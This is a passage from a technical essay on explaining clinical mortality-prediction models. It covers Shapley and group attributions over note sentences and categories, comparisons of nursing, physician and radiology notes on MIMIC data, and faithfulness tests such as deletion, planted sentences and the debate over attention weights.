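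| How does the whole estimate divide among the sentences? | Shapley values, with copies grouped | About 1,740 runs with KernelSHAP, or 17,400 with 100 sampled orders |
| The same, for a long-input model that is expensive to run | Integrated gradients | About 300 forward and backward passes |
| Does one sentence change the effect of another? | Interaction scores for selected pairs | One extra run per pair after occlusion |
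| How much did each sentence vector count in the average? | Attention weights | No extra runs |

Occlusion is a sensible default for a first look. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which scores pieces of text to shorten a language model's input, similarly found that leaving out one piece at a time is reasonable when computing power is limited, and that Shapley values are better when accuracy matters more. An audit of treatment-limitation orders shouldn't rely on single-sentence occlusion, because staff tend to repeat those orders.

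Also running the sentence-alone test doubles the number of runs to about 350 and helps find sentences whose contribution occlusion misses. A sentence that scores high alone and zero under occlusion usually has a copy or paraphrase elsewhere in the record, or another sentence that cancels it. Whoever reports either score should find that other sentence first.

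## Comparing nursing, physician and radiology notes

Sentence scores can be added up by note category to compare nursing, physician and radiology notes. But "nursing notes matter most" could mean that they moved this patient's score the furthest, that they predict death best across many patients, or that they add the most to a model that already has vital signs and laboratory results. Each claim needs its own evidence. In Bakumenko and colleagues' model, for example, the notes predict death better than the vital signs do, but the vital signs contribute more to the typical patient's score.

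### Dividing one patient's score by category

In the five-sentence record, the comfort-measures statement appears twice, once from a physician and once copied by a nurse. If the next nurse copies it again, the predicted risk doesn't change, because the model already had the statement, but three copies now share its contribution of 2.0 in log-odds.

The obvious way to score a category is to sum the Shapley values of its sentences. The three copies split 2.0 equally, so each gets 0.67. Nursing scores 2.53, from 1.2 for the vasopressors and two shares of 0.67, and the physician's note scores 0.67.

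The alternative is to treat each category as a single contributor that is either entirely present or absent. The three categories can be added to the record in six orders. In three, the nursing notes come before the physician's note, so they add 3.2 and the physician's note adds nothing. In the other three, the physician's note adds 2.0 and the nursing notes add only the 1.2 for the vasopressors. Averaged over all six orders, the nursing notes contribute 2.2 and the physician's note contributes 1.0.

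| Method | Nursing | Physician | Radiology | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed Shapley values, one nursing copy | 2.20 | 1.00 | −0.30 | 2.9 |
| Summed Shapley values, two nursing copies | 2.53 | 0.67 | −0.30 | 2.9 |
| Category-level Shapley values, one or two copies | 2.20 | 1.00 | −0.30 | 2.9 |
| Removing the whole category | 1.20 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.9 |
| The category alone | 3.20 | 2.00 | −0.30 | 4.9 |

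Summing sentence attributions gives a category more credit when its notes repeat a statement. If the nursing notes copied a physician's decision nine times, the physician notes would get 0.2. Category-level values don't depend on how many times the nurses copy the statement, because a category either contains it or doesn't.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) proved in *groupShapley* that the two methods agree if the groups are statistically independent and the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate functions, one per group. Independence matters only for methods that estimate missing inputs from the remaining ones. With plain deletion, it is enough for the model to be additive across note categories. Additivity fails when staff copy a statement from one category to another. The totals can still agree by coincidence. For example, if two categories each contain one copy, the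 two sentences split the credit equally, and so do the two categories.

Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summing, which also takes more computation. Exact Shapley values for three categories need 2³ = 8 model runs. All 13 MIMIC-III categories other than discharge summaries would need 8,192, so it makes sense to merge the rare ones. Merging down to six groups would reduce this to 64 runs. The usual Shapley guarantees also hold for whole categories, as *Why Groups Matter* (2024) explains.

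The nursing group scores 2.2, but the ordinary Shapley values of its sentences add up to 2.53, so they can't show how much of the 2.2 came from each sentence. Owen values avoid this mismatch. *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes a two-step procedure that first divides the credit among the groups and then divides each group's share among its members, using the Shapley rule both times. Under this procedure, the vasopressor sentence gets 1.2, each nursing copy gets 0.5, and the physician's sentence gets 1.0. According to *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021), Owen values always match the group-level result and ordinary Shapley values do not.

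The drawback is that the same words now score 1.0 in one note and 0.5 in another. An auditor could conclude from this that the model gives more weight to physician notes than to nursing notes, when the difference only reflects how many copies each group has.

All of these methods have to split the shared statement's contribution between the nursing and physician notes. The same eight runs can also be reported without splitting it, as 1.2 from information only in the nursing notes, zero from information only in the physician's note, 2.0 from information in both, and −0.3 from radiology. This version is probably the most useful for an audit, since it shows that the physician's note scores zero on removal because of the overlap.

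### An exact split between vital signs and notes

Bakumenko's additive last step avoids the problem because the split between vital signs and notes is the same whichever attribution method an auditor uses. However, the model joins all the notes into one document, so the split doesn't separate nursing notes from physician notes. The design could be extended by training one model per note category and combining their outputs with logistic regression. The category scores would then be exact, but the combined model would miss anything that depends on reading two categories together.

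The team also reports each source's share, which is the absolute size of its term divided by the sum of both absolute sizes. The median share for notes was about 0.37. The share doesn't show whether a source raised or lowered the predicted risk. If the vital signs add 1.5 to a patient's log-odds of death and the notes subtract 0.5, the notes' share is 25%, the same as if they had added 0.5. Because the model standardises both inputs, a term of zero means that the notes' score was about average. Notes full of relevant detail can therefore have a share near zero if the favourable and unfavourable findings balance.

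The two components' risk estimates fell on opposite sides of 50% for 394 of the 2,448 test patients, and 27.9% of those 394 died. The notes component gave the higher estimate in 360 of these cases. However, it overestimates risk before calibration. According to the paper's recalibration figures, its raw 50% corresponds to a true risk of about 19%. Many of the 360 disagreements would probably have disappeared if the team had compared calibrated estimates, so they don't by themselves show that the notes contain evidence of danger that is absent from the vital signs.

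### How well each category predicts across patients

Hsu and colleagues compared note categories in pairs. For each pair, they used only admissions with notes in both categories, sampled the text so that both categories had the same length, and gave each category's text separately to a model trained on all the notes. They repeated the sampling ten times and averaged the results.

Among notes from the first 24 hours, nursing notes best predicted death in hospital. ECG reports always ranked last, and their brevity can't be the reason because the texts compared were equal in length. A second type of model gave similar results.

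In the same study, the "assessment and plan" section of the last physician note predicted death better than all the patient's notes together. When the team instead chose sentences by their similarity to earlier notes, the least similar ones worked best, presumably because they describe what has changed.

One section of the latest physician note can outperform the full record because the main model, a logistic regression, weighs each word relative to the rest of the text. A decisive phrase therefore counts for less in a long record. Some of the section's advantage may also come from recency, since the full record includes text from many hours earlier.

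This finding fits the nursing result better than it first seems to. A random sample from a long physician note probably contains many examination findings and copied results but little of the plan. Equal-length sampling measures the predictive value of a typical stretch of text, so the nursing notes' better result doesn't show that a nurse's assessment predicts better than a physician's.

*XAI for Better Exploitation of Text in Medical Decision Support* (Ravichandran, Grune and colleagues, 2024) also found that nursing notes gave better predictions, this time compared with admission notes. A BERT model reached an AUPRC of 0.37 with nursing notes and 0.30 with admission notes, even though it often had to truncate the nursing notes.

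### What notes add to measurements

A category of note can predict mortality well and still add nothing if the measurements already contain the same information. Hsu's team found that notes as a whole added almost nothing to the measurements, while Husmann and colleagues found a clear gain. The table lists the AUPRCs from these two studies and two later ones, all on MIMIC-III.

| Study | Structured data | Structured alone | Notes alone | Both | Gain from notes |
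|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues, logistic regression, 24 hours | 767 types | 0.567 | 0.288 | 0.575 | 0.008 |
| Hsu and colleagues, logistic regression, 48 hours | 767 types | 0.547 | 0.292 | 0.558 | 0.011 |
| Hsu and colleagues, averaged word vectors, 48 hours | 767 types | 0.519 | 0.341 | 0.520 | 0.001 |
| Husmann and colleagues, 48 hours | 17 types | 0.498 | 0.341 | 0.527 | 0.029 |
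| Ravichandran, Grune and colleagues, nursing notes, 48 hours | 17 types | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Bakumenko and colleagues, 48 hours | 17 types | 0.485 | 0.526 | 0.565 | 0.080 |

The prediction time doesn't explain the disagreement between Hsu and Husmann, because Hsu's gain is just as small at 48 hours. The quality of the text model doesn't explain it either, because Hsu's averaged word vectors and Husmann's transformer both reached 0.341 from notes alone.

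The range of measurements is a better explanation. Husmann's 17 types come from a standard benchmark and include heart rate, blood pressure and the Glasgow Coma Scale, but the only blood tests are glucose and pH, so creatinine, lactate and bilirubin are missing. A note that mentions failing kidneys therefore adds information to Husmann's model, while a model with 767 types of measurement probably already has the laboratory result. Hsu's team gives the same explanation for an earlier study that found notes useful when compared with only age, sex and a SAPS II score.

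How the models combine their inputs may also matter. Hsu's team calculated six statistics over seven time periods for each type of measurement, giving 32,214 numbers per patient, and added the text features to these. With so many inputs, the model could easily miss a modest signal from the notes. Husmann's model instead uses attention to look up relevant notes for each time step.

Husmann's gain is also uncertain because it depends on the baseline. The 0.498 is the score of the team's own transformer using only measurements. The benchmark's older LSTM scored 0.515 on measurements alone, with a wide margin of error, and the model with notes scored only 0.012 higher than that. However, the team withheld each patient's last note, which may have lowered the gain.

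Bakumenko's gain is the largest in the table. The team uses the same 17 types of measurement, but their text model is far stronger because they trained all of it on the mortality task and it accepts long inputs. Adding the vital signs still improved on the notes alone by 0.039. The paper reports that AUPRC falls by 0.109 when notes are missing. This drop overstates the value of the notes because the fallback is a recalibrated version of the vital-signs model that ranks patients slightly worse (0.456) than the original (0.485).

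None of these studies tests a strong text model against a model with as many measurements as Hsu's 767. The safest conclusion for now is that notes help a model with few measurements, while how much they help one with many is unknown. Outside MIMIC, *Is Clinical Text Enough?* (2026) found that combining notes with structured data worked best for predicting short-term death in heart-failure patients at one French hospital. Large language models performed poorly in that study and handled structured data inconsistently.

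### Which categories produced Husmann's gain

Husmann's team added the note categories to the measurements one at a time, first from rarest to most common, then in the opposite order.

| Category | Change in AUPRC, rarest first | Change in AUPRC, most common first |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing | +0.013 | +0.027 |
| Radiology | +0.019 | +0.001 |
| Physician | −0.003 | −0.003 |

Radiology reports appear to be the most valuable category if they are added before nursing notes, but almost worthless if they are added after. The two categories evidently share much of their useful information, which is the problem of the copied statement again, at the scale of a whole dataset. Averaging over the two orders gives nursing 0.020 and radiology 0.010. But the team's eight groups of notes can be added in 40,320 orders, and the margins of error on the individual results are as large as 0.016, so the only safe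 conclusion is that the gain comes from these two categories together.

The team concludes that physician notes don't help because they summarise measurements the model already has. That is plausible, but there are two other explanations. Few admissions have physician notes, so even a large benefit for those patients would barely change the overall figure. The model also splits long notes into pieces of 128 tokens and averages the results. An average physician note fills about 11 pieces, and its assessment and plan may take up only one or two. Hsu's result suggests this averaging could dilute the most useful part of the note. A fairer test would give the model the assessment and plan separately and score only patients whose notes include them.

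Some of the nursing notes' predictive value comes from recording decisions about treatment. Husmann's team studied a related task, predicting death within 24 hours. In two patients they examined in detail, the predicted risk rose when the model received a nursing note about a do-not-resuscitate order or the likelihood of one. Few of the 17 measurements could carry that information. Hospitals often also record resuscitation status in a structured field, and if Hsu's 767 types included it, the notes had less to add.

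### Radiology text that seems useless alone

*Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (March 2026) reports the opposite pattern to Hsu's. Radiology text alone reached an AUROC of 0.527, barely better than guessing, but adding it to vital signs and laboratory values raised AUPRC from 0.137 to 0.191.

Every hour, the model predicted whether the patient would newly deteriorate within 24 hours, meaning die in the ICU or start mechanical ventilation or drugs to raise blood pressure. Deterioration followed only 2.8% of the predictions. The model's text input was the latest radiology report, cut to 512 tokens, so the text often stayed the same from one hour to the next while the patient's condition changed. A third of the stays had no report.

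The near-chance result is therefore weak evidence about radiology reports in general. Yang and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.818 when predicting death from the notes in MIMIC-IV, which for the first 48 hours should be almost entirely radiology reports. Even so, the nursing and physician notes missing from MIMIC-IV seem to matter. On MIMIC-III, their model had a higher AUPRC with notes alone (0.585) than with measurements alone (0.503). On MIMIC-IV, it did better with measurements (0.520) than with notes (0.451), although the patients also differ between the datasets.

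Text that predicts almost nothing alone can still improve AUPRC by 39% if its meaning depends on the measurements. For example, "new infiltrate" may matter much more when a patient's oxygen level is falling than when it is steady. But the inputs also included age, sex and whether the patient had any notes, and the paper doesn't separate their effect from that of the reports. Retraining the model with each patient given someone else's report would separate them. If most of the gain remained, it could not have come from the words in the reports.

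### Length, frequency and who gets which notes

Clinicians write more about sicker patients. Zijiang Yang (2026), in *Enhance the after-discharge mortality rate prediction via learning from the medical notes*, studied 6,365 MIMIC-III patients with kidney failure who left the hospital alive. In every note category, longer notes were associated with lower survival. The correlation was weak for nursing notes (−0.08) and strongest for discharge summaries (−0.23). A model that counts words can learn this association without using what the words mean.

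The study also shows how unreliable a model's internal category weights can be as a measure of influence. The model multiplied the word counts from each category by a learned weight before adding them together. Physician notes had a weight of only 0.001, compared with 0.230 for respiratory notes. But when Zijiang Yang changed the word counts and measured the effect on the prediction, adjusted for note length, physician notes had the larger effect (0.38 against −0.05). MIMIC-III also stores nursing notes under two labels, "Nursing" and "Nursing/other", whose weights had opposite signs, so reporting either weight as the influence of nursing notes would misrepresent the notes under the other label.

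Nursing and radiology notes may be valuable because there are so many of them. Husmann's team argues otherwise, since the model attends to only a few, but a category with five times as many notes has more chances to contain the one that matters and is more likely to have a recent one.

Missing note categories also affect averages. Suppose physician notes move the log-odds by 1.0 on average in patients who have them, and nursing notes by 0.4. Physician notes exist for 18.2% of admissions and nursing notes for 73.0%, so the averages over all admissions, counting missing notes as zero, are 0.18 and 0.29, and nursing notes now rank higher. A report on categories should give both averages and the number of patients used to calculate each.

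Staff also don't write notes at random. A social worker's note may exist because the family needed help with a hard decision, and a radiology report exists because someone ordered a scan. A note's existence can therefore predict death regardless of its content, and the same is true of measurements. When Ravichandran, Grune and colleagues removed height and weight, which were often missing and filled in with default values, AUPRC fell from 0.42 to 0.38, a bigger change than the nursing notes made.

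This also complicates category-level attribution. Removing every nursing note makes a patient's record look like the training records that had none, but those came from different kinds of patients, or perhaps from years when the hospital stored its notes differently. Before relying on the comparison, an auditor should check that the model's predictions are calibrated for patients who really have no notes in that category.

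A simple control for most of these problems is a model trained on the same patients using only the number of notes in each category, their total length and the time of the latest one. If it predicts nearly as well as the model with the text, the category's apparent value comes mostly from how much staff wrote and when.

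## Checking that the scores reflect what the model does

Errors in the sentence scores carry over into the category totals, and a ranked list of sentences looks just as convincing when the scores are wrong. The scores therefore need separate tests of faithfulness, which is how well they reflect what the model does. These tests do not require a clinician, because they compare the explanation with the model's behaviour and not with the patient's condition. An explanation can therefore be faithful even when the prediction is bad, in which case it lists the bad reasons behind it.

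The tests below are ordered from least to most effort. None of them is enough alone, and some popular ones are biased by design towards a particular attribution method.

### Removing the top-ranked sentences

If the model relied on the top-ranked sentences, removing them should lower the predicted risk. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) proposed this kind of test for neural networks in general. It also pointed out that when erasing something improves a prediction, the model was probably wrong to give it weight.

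DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined the two measures that most later work uses:

comprehensiveness = risk(full record) − risk(record without the top-ranked sentences)

sufficiency = risk(full record) − risk(top-ranked sentences alone)

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, meaning that removing the chosen sentences changes the estimate substantially, and low sufficiency, meaning that those sentences alone nearly reproduce it.

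With all five sentences in the record, the predicted risk is 0.668. A ("On two vasopressors") ranks first by Shapley value, and B ("Comfort measures only") ties for second with its copy, C. Removing A and B lowers the risk to 0.378, so comprehensiveness is 0.290. Removing C as well lowers the risk to 0.076 and raises comprehensiveness to 0.592. A and B alone give a risk of 0.731, so sufficiency is −0.063. Sufficiency is negative because A and B are scored without D ("No pneumothorax"), which lowers the risk.

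These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison. The random baseline is the average over all ten ways to pick two sentences from five.

| Sentences chosen | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.290 | −0.063 |
| A and E ("Skin intact") | 0.290 | 0.399 |
| B and C | 0.454 | 0.218 |
| Average of all ten pairs | 0.136 | 0.256 |

Comprehensiveness is the same for A and B as for A and E, because removing B has no more effect than removing E, a useless sentence about skin, while C is still there. Sufficiency differs between the two pairs. B and C score highest on comprehensiveness, but A and B score highest on sufficiency, so reporting only one measure partly determines which explanation looks best.

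The random sentences should match the chosen ones in length and, if possible, in note category. Otherwise the test may only show that removing a lot of text changes the estimate more than removing a little.

DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and average the results, so that the score doesn't depend on a single list length. For a record of 174 sentences, these percentages are about 2, 9, 17, 35 and 87 sentences. Only the shortest two or three of these lists resemble what a reader would see on a screen.

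DeYoung's formulas need two adjustments for mortality prediction. They follow the probability of whichever class the model predicts, which is survival for most ICU patients. It is simpler to follow the predicted risk of death for every patient instead, and to test the sentences that raise it separately from those that lower it. Averages over patients should also appear in log-odds, because effects in low-risk patients are hard to see on the probability scale.

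DeYoung and colleagues compared three ways of ranking words against a random ranking. The table shows results for two of their datasets, one of film reviews and one of articles about clinical trials, where the model has to say whether a treatment had an effect. The last column shows how well each ranking agrees with the passages that human annotators marked as evidence (AUPRC).

| Ranking | Reviews: comprehensiveness | Reviews: sufficiency | Trials: comprehensiveness | Trials: agreement with people |
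|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | −0.002 | 0.506 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.046 | 0.016 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | −0.001 | 0.014 |

On the trial articles, attention agreed with the human markings far better than the other rankings, but removing the words it ranked highest had no more effect on the classifier than removing random words. A reviewer judging by eye would have picked attention as the best explanation. However, the classifier was weak (F1 0.429), and when a model has learned little, there is little for any ranking method to detect.

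A deletion test shows that the model's output depends on the removed text, given everything that remains. It can't show that the remaining text doesn't matter, and it misses the effect of repeated text unless all the copies are removed together.

### When a shortened record looks unfamiliar

The standard objection to deleting sentences is that the edited record differs from everything in the training data. The predicted risk may fall because the evidence is gone or because the model responds unpredictably to unfamiliar input.

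This problem is more serious when more of the record is missing. Real records vary widely in length, so one that has lost 2 of its 174 sentences is hardly unusual. A record reduced to 2 sentences may be shorter than any in the model's training data, which makes sufficiency the more doubtful of the two measures. The random baseline helps because random deletions shorten the record by the same amount, but it doesn't correct for cases where the remaining sentences make an unlikely combination.

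There are three common replies.

ROAR ("remove and retrain") deletes the top-ranked inputs from every training and test example, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. The new model is trained only on shortened records, so the shortened test records resemble its training data. DeYoung and colleagues note that their measures differ from ROAR mainly in reusing the existing model.

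ROAR retrains the model after deleting text, so it shows whether other information in the data can replace what was deleted. If a mortality model depends heavily on "comfort measures only" and that statement is deleted everywhere, a new model will learn to use "chaplain visited" and "morphine infusion started" instead. AUROC may barely move, even though the original model relied on the deleted statement. This makes ROAR a poor way to audit a model that a hospital is already running, but it is useful for deciding what to filter out of the data. Cho's team used a similar method when they masked planning words in notes about spine surgery and retrained.

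Instead of deleting sentences, the tester can replace each one with an ordinary sentence of similar length from the same note category in another patient's record, and average the results over several swaps. This preserves the record's length and shape. It is hard to decide what counts as ordinary, because a replacement such as "full code" is itself evidence about mortality risk. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, still lists the choice of baseline for removed text as an unsettled problem.

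Randomly dropping some sentences from each record during training teaches the model to estimate risk from incomplete notes, which makes its predictions on shortened records meaningful. This has to happen before the audit because it produces a different model, and the builder should check that AUROC and calibration on complete records haven't worsened.

However, masking in training doesn't guarantee faithful scores. Of the five methods compared on Kamalov's dementia model, adding a flag for missing tests led to the least misplaced credit, but none eliminated it. When four tests were missing at once, they still received between 28% and 45% of the total credit.

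Running both the deletion test and the replacement test is usually enough. If both rank the same statements at the top, unfamiliar input probably doesn't explain the result. If they disagree, neither result should be reported as a finding about the notes until someone has worked out why.

### Planting a sentence with a known effect

Deletion tests compare one set of model runs with another. Testers who plant a sentence decide in advance what its effect will be, so they can check the scores against an answer that doesn't come from any attribution method.

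The exact version wraps the trained model in a rule. The tester adds a meaningless sentence, say "Form 12 filed", to some records and defines a new model:

new log-odds = F(record without the planted sentence) + 2.0 if the planted sentence is present

The planted sentence now contributes exactly 2.0, so occlusion and Shapley values should both give it that score. If they don't, the code has an error. Common causes are sentence positions that are off by one and text that the truncation limit has changed without warning. A harder test uses a rule that adds 2.0 when either of two planted copies is present. Single-sentence occlusion will then give both copies zero, and a method that groups copies should give the pair 2.0.

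A sentence with no effect is equally easy to plant. The model doesn't process text beyond its length limit, so a sentence placed there must have a score of zero.

The wrapped model tests the attribution software but doesn't test how well the scores reflect evidence the network has learned for itself, and attention weights can't reflect the rule at all. To test learned evidence, the tester plants the sentence in the training data. Suppose "Form 12 filed" goes into the records of 90% of the patients who died and 10% of those who survived, regardless of what else the notes contain. A model that learns this perfectly should add ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, to the log-odds when the sentence is present and subtract 2.2 when it is absent. Deleting the sentence should therefore lower the log-odds by 4.4. With 60% and 40%, the expected drop is 0.8, which is closer to the size of effect an auditor is likely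 to look for.

If the measured drop is far from the expected one, the model may have learned the pattern imperfectly. The tester should first check on new records that the planted sentence shifts the model's predictions. If it does, and an attribution method still ranks that sentence low, the method has failed.

Passing the planted-sentence test is limited evidence that a method works on real notes, because the planted sentence always has the same wording and nothing else in the record repeats its information. A method that finds "Form 12 filed" every time could still miss a decision to limit treatment that appears in six notes and is phrased differently in each. Planting several phrasings, some of them together in the same record, helps address this.

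### Randomising the model, retraining it and rewording the notes

Kamalov cites research which found that attribution methods can produce plausible-looking results that hardly depend on the model or its training data. To check for this, an auditor can replace the model's learned weights with random numbers, recalculate the scores and correlate the two rankings. If "pupils fixed" still ranks at the top, the method was responding to something about the text, such as unusual words or sentence length.

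In a hierarchical classifier with a pretrained sentence encoder, it makes sense to randomise the layers above the encoder first, since that is where the model learned about mortality. A related check is to train the model on shuffled outcomes, so that there is nothing to learn, and see whether the explanations still seem clinically sensible. Passing either check rules out one kind of failure, but doesn't establish that the scores have the right size or even the right sign.

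Changing the training seed gives a neural network different random starting weights, and two models trained on the same notes with different seeds can have the same AUROC but rank the sentences differently. Both explanations can still be faithful. If one model relies on the physician's statement and the other on the nurse's copy, their explanations should differ. A finding that one model relies on a particular sentence may therefore not hold for other models trained on the same notes, and a hospital that retrains its model every year can't assume that last year's explanations apply to the new one.

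*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that this is unavoidable when inputs are copied or closely related. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one depends more on B and the other more on C. A faithful ranking has to put B first for one model and C first for the other, while a stable ranking has to give the same order for both. No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, which in this paper means putting every pair in some order. The argument takes four lines, and the paper includes a version checked in the proof language Lean.

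Giving up one of the three requirements resolves the conflict. For copied text, completeness is the easiest to give up, because if B and C form one statement, nobody needs to know which copy ranks higher. This works less well for sentences that merely tend to occur together, such as reports of a falling blood pressure and a rising dose of norepinephrine. For those, averaging the scores of several trained models gives a steadier ranking, but that ranking describes the group of models rather than the one in use.

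Rewording tests stability for a single model. A clinician rewrites some sentences without changing their meaning, for example "pupils fixed" as "pupils do not react to light", and the tester records two changes:

- **The risk changes.** The model is sensitive to wording, and a faithful score should change with it. This is a finding about the model.
- **The risk stays the same but the scores move.** The explanation may be unstable, or the model may have reached the same answer by another route. Removing the reworded sentence settles which.

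Large language models can produce the rewordings quickly, but a clinician still has to check them. A small change in wording can change the meaning, as when "comfort measures only" becomes "family considering comfort measures".

### The dispute over attention weights

Whether attention weights explain anything was the subject of a sharp exchange in 2019, much of it using MIMIC-III.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should roughly agree with other measures of importance, and changing it should change the prediction. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Two rankings with a τ of 0.4 put about 70% of pairs in the same order. Two of their tasks, detecting diabetes and distinguishing chronic from acute anaemia, used MIMIC-III discharge summaries. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019)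 then repeated the analysis in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* on tasks that included predicting death within a year, using the notes up to discharge but not the discharge summary.

The table gives the average τ between attention and gradients, with separate values for the two outcome classes where they differ. An LSTM mixes information between words before the attention layer, whereas the simple encoder handles each word separately.

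| Task | LSTM | Simple encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.38 and 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Anaemia type | 0.42 and 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.37 and 0.38 | 0.64 and 0.65 |
| Death within a year | 0.33 and 0.35 | 0.76 |

To test whether attention weights affected the predictions of trained models, Jain and Wallace shuffled each document's weights 100 times. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, and found such weights for many documents. The main exception was patients with diabetes, probably because the answer depends on a few words, such as the name of the disease, and without them the model gets the answer wrong.

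Jain and colleagues report that adding attention to an LSTM raised its AUROC for predicting mortality from 0.74 to 0.83, although a plain logistic regression on word counts reached 0.82. When they replaced the learned attention weights with ones derived from that regression, without retraining, the LSTM still scored 0.80. Two quite different patterns of attention gave almost the same ranking of patients.

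Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights. They argued that a model computes its attention from the text, using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, so it would never produce weights that somebody inserts by hand, separately for each document. They also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. Finally, they pointed out that Jain and Wallace had not measured how much attention varies between ordinary training runs, so nobody could tell how unusual the alternative weights were.

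In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. One retrains the model with all attention weights fixed to be equal. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on anaemia, so the learned weights contributed to performance on both. On a set of news articles, F1 only fell from 0.964 to 0.960, and they dropped that dataset, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Another test trained eight models from different random seeds. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely between seeds, which made the extreme alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace less remarkable.

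The third test used the LSTM's attention weights in a much simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights contain information about which words matter, they should improve this network's predictions too.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes F1 | Anaemia F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 |
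| Taken from an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The adversarial model in the last row comes from their fourth test, which partly supports the other side. They trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while attending to different words. On diabetes, one such model matched the original F1 of 0.775, though its attention differed from the original's by an average of 0.41 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. So a properly trained model can make the same predictions with very different attention. But on diabetes the altered weights helped the simple network much less, which suggests the original weights had captured something about the words themselves.

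In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the models closest to those in question here, hierarchical attention networks with a layer of attention over sentences. They removed a sentence by setting its weight to zero and rescaling the others to add up to 1, then checked whether the predicted class changed. The texts were online reviews and questions, with five or ten classes. In 84% to 90% of the documents, depending on the dataset, the class stayed the same whether they removed the highest-weighted sentence or a random one. In only 8% to 12%, removing the highest-weighted sentence changed the class but removing the random one did not.

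They also removed items in order from the top of a ranking until the predicted class changed. For every model that mixed information between items, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models with no mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

How much of this applies to sentence-level attention in ICU notes?

The effect of mixing information across the text almost certainly generalizes, since it appears in all of Jain and colleagues' clinical tasks and in Serrano and Smith's networks. An attention weight is more informative about a sentence when the model encodes sentences separately than when a transformer has already mixed information between them. Even with separate encoding, the weight doesn't show whether the sentence raised or lowered the predicted risk of death.

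Serrano and Smith's percentages don't carry over to clinical notes. Their documents averaged between 4 and 16 sentences, compared with 174 in Si and Roberts's records. A change in predicted class is also a crude measure when most patients' predicted risk is far below any alarm threshold. With ten times as many sentences, many of them copies, I expect the top-weighted sentence to matter less, but this needs to be measured on the model in question.

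The diabetes exception probably applies only in part to mortality prediction. Few words in a note indicate that a patient will die as clearly as the name of a disease indicates a diagnosis. Treatment-limitation orders come closest, so attention might well be more informative for patients who have one than for other patients.

The equal-weights test applies directly to sentence attention and is worth running first. Rios and Abu-Hanna's local design is already an equal-weights model at sentence level, and it ranked patients about as well as their best hierarchical model. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's criterion, there is little reason to treat sentence attention as an explanation on that benchmark.

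Later work still doesn't support reading attention weights as explanations. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey and Vashisht, 2022) studied tasks in which only one segment of the input determines the answer, and found that ordinary training can produce accurate models whose attention fails to identify that segment. Methods that encourage sparse attention helped on those tasks, but in mortality prediction, sparse attention across sentences made the predictions worse. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) looked at language models told not to use a particular word. The share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it avoided it, so attention didn't indicate which would happen.

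Both sides of the 2019 exchange can be right, because they were defending different claims. The claim that the model gave a sentence a weight of 0.3, for example, is true by definition, but the claim that it predicted a high risk because of that sentence requires a deletion test. Once somebody has run that test, the attention weight adds very little.

### A limit on methods whose scores add up

The scores still need testing if attention is replaced with Shapley values or integrated gradients. Both methods are complete, meaning that their scores add up to the whole change in the output, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. (*The Attribution Impossibility* uses "complete" in a different sense.) Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for reasonably flexible models, including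 neural networks, a user relying on scores from complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

The record with the cancelled plan shows that a reader who has only the scores can't tell what deleting a sentence would do. P ("Plan: comfort measures only") has a Shapley value of +1.0, but deleting it doesn't change the prediction, because Q has cancelled it. In another record, a sentence with the same score might simply add 1.0 to the log-odds, and deleting it would lower them by 1.0.

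The theorem shows that these methods can fail this badly, but not how often they do, and they may cause few problems with a mortality model that is close to additive. Bilodeau and colleagues give practical advice that suits an audit well. They recommend deciding exactly what question the explanation has to answer, then answering it by running the model repeatedly. To check whether a patient's estimate would fall below the alarm threshold without the comfort-care statements, an auditor needs only two runs, one with all copies of the statements and one with none.

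### Why the criteria disagree

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency preferred different pairs of sentences in the five-sentence record. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these criteria can disagree in other cases too. It adds a third criterion, infidelity, which is the average squared gap between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that occurs. Its example is a model with four inputs that scores 20 when all are present, and adding an input never lowers the score. Three explanations of this model each rank a different pair of inputs highest.

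| Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

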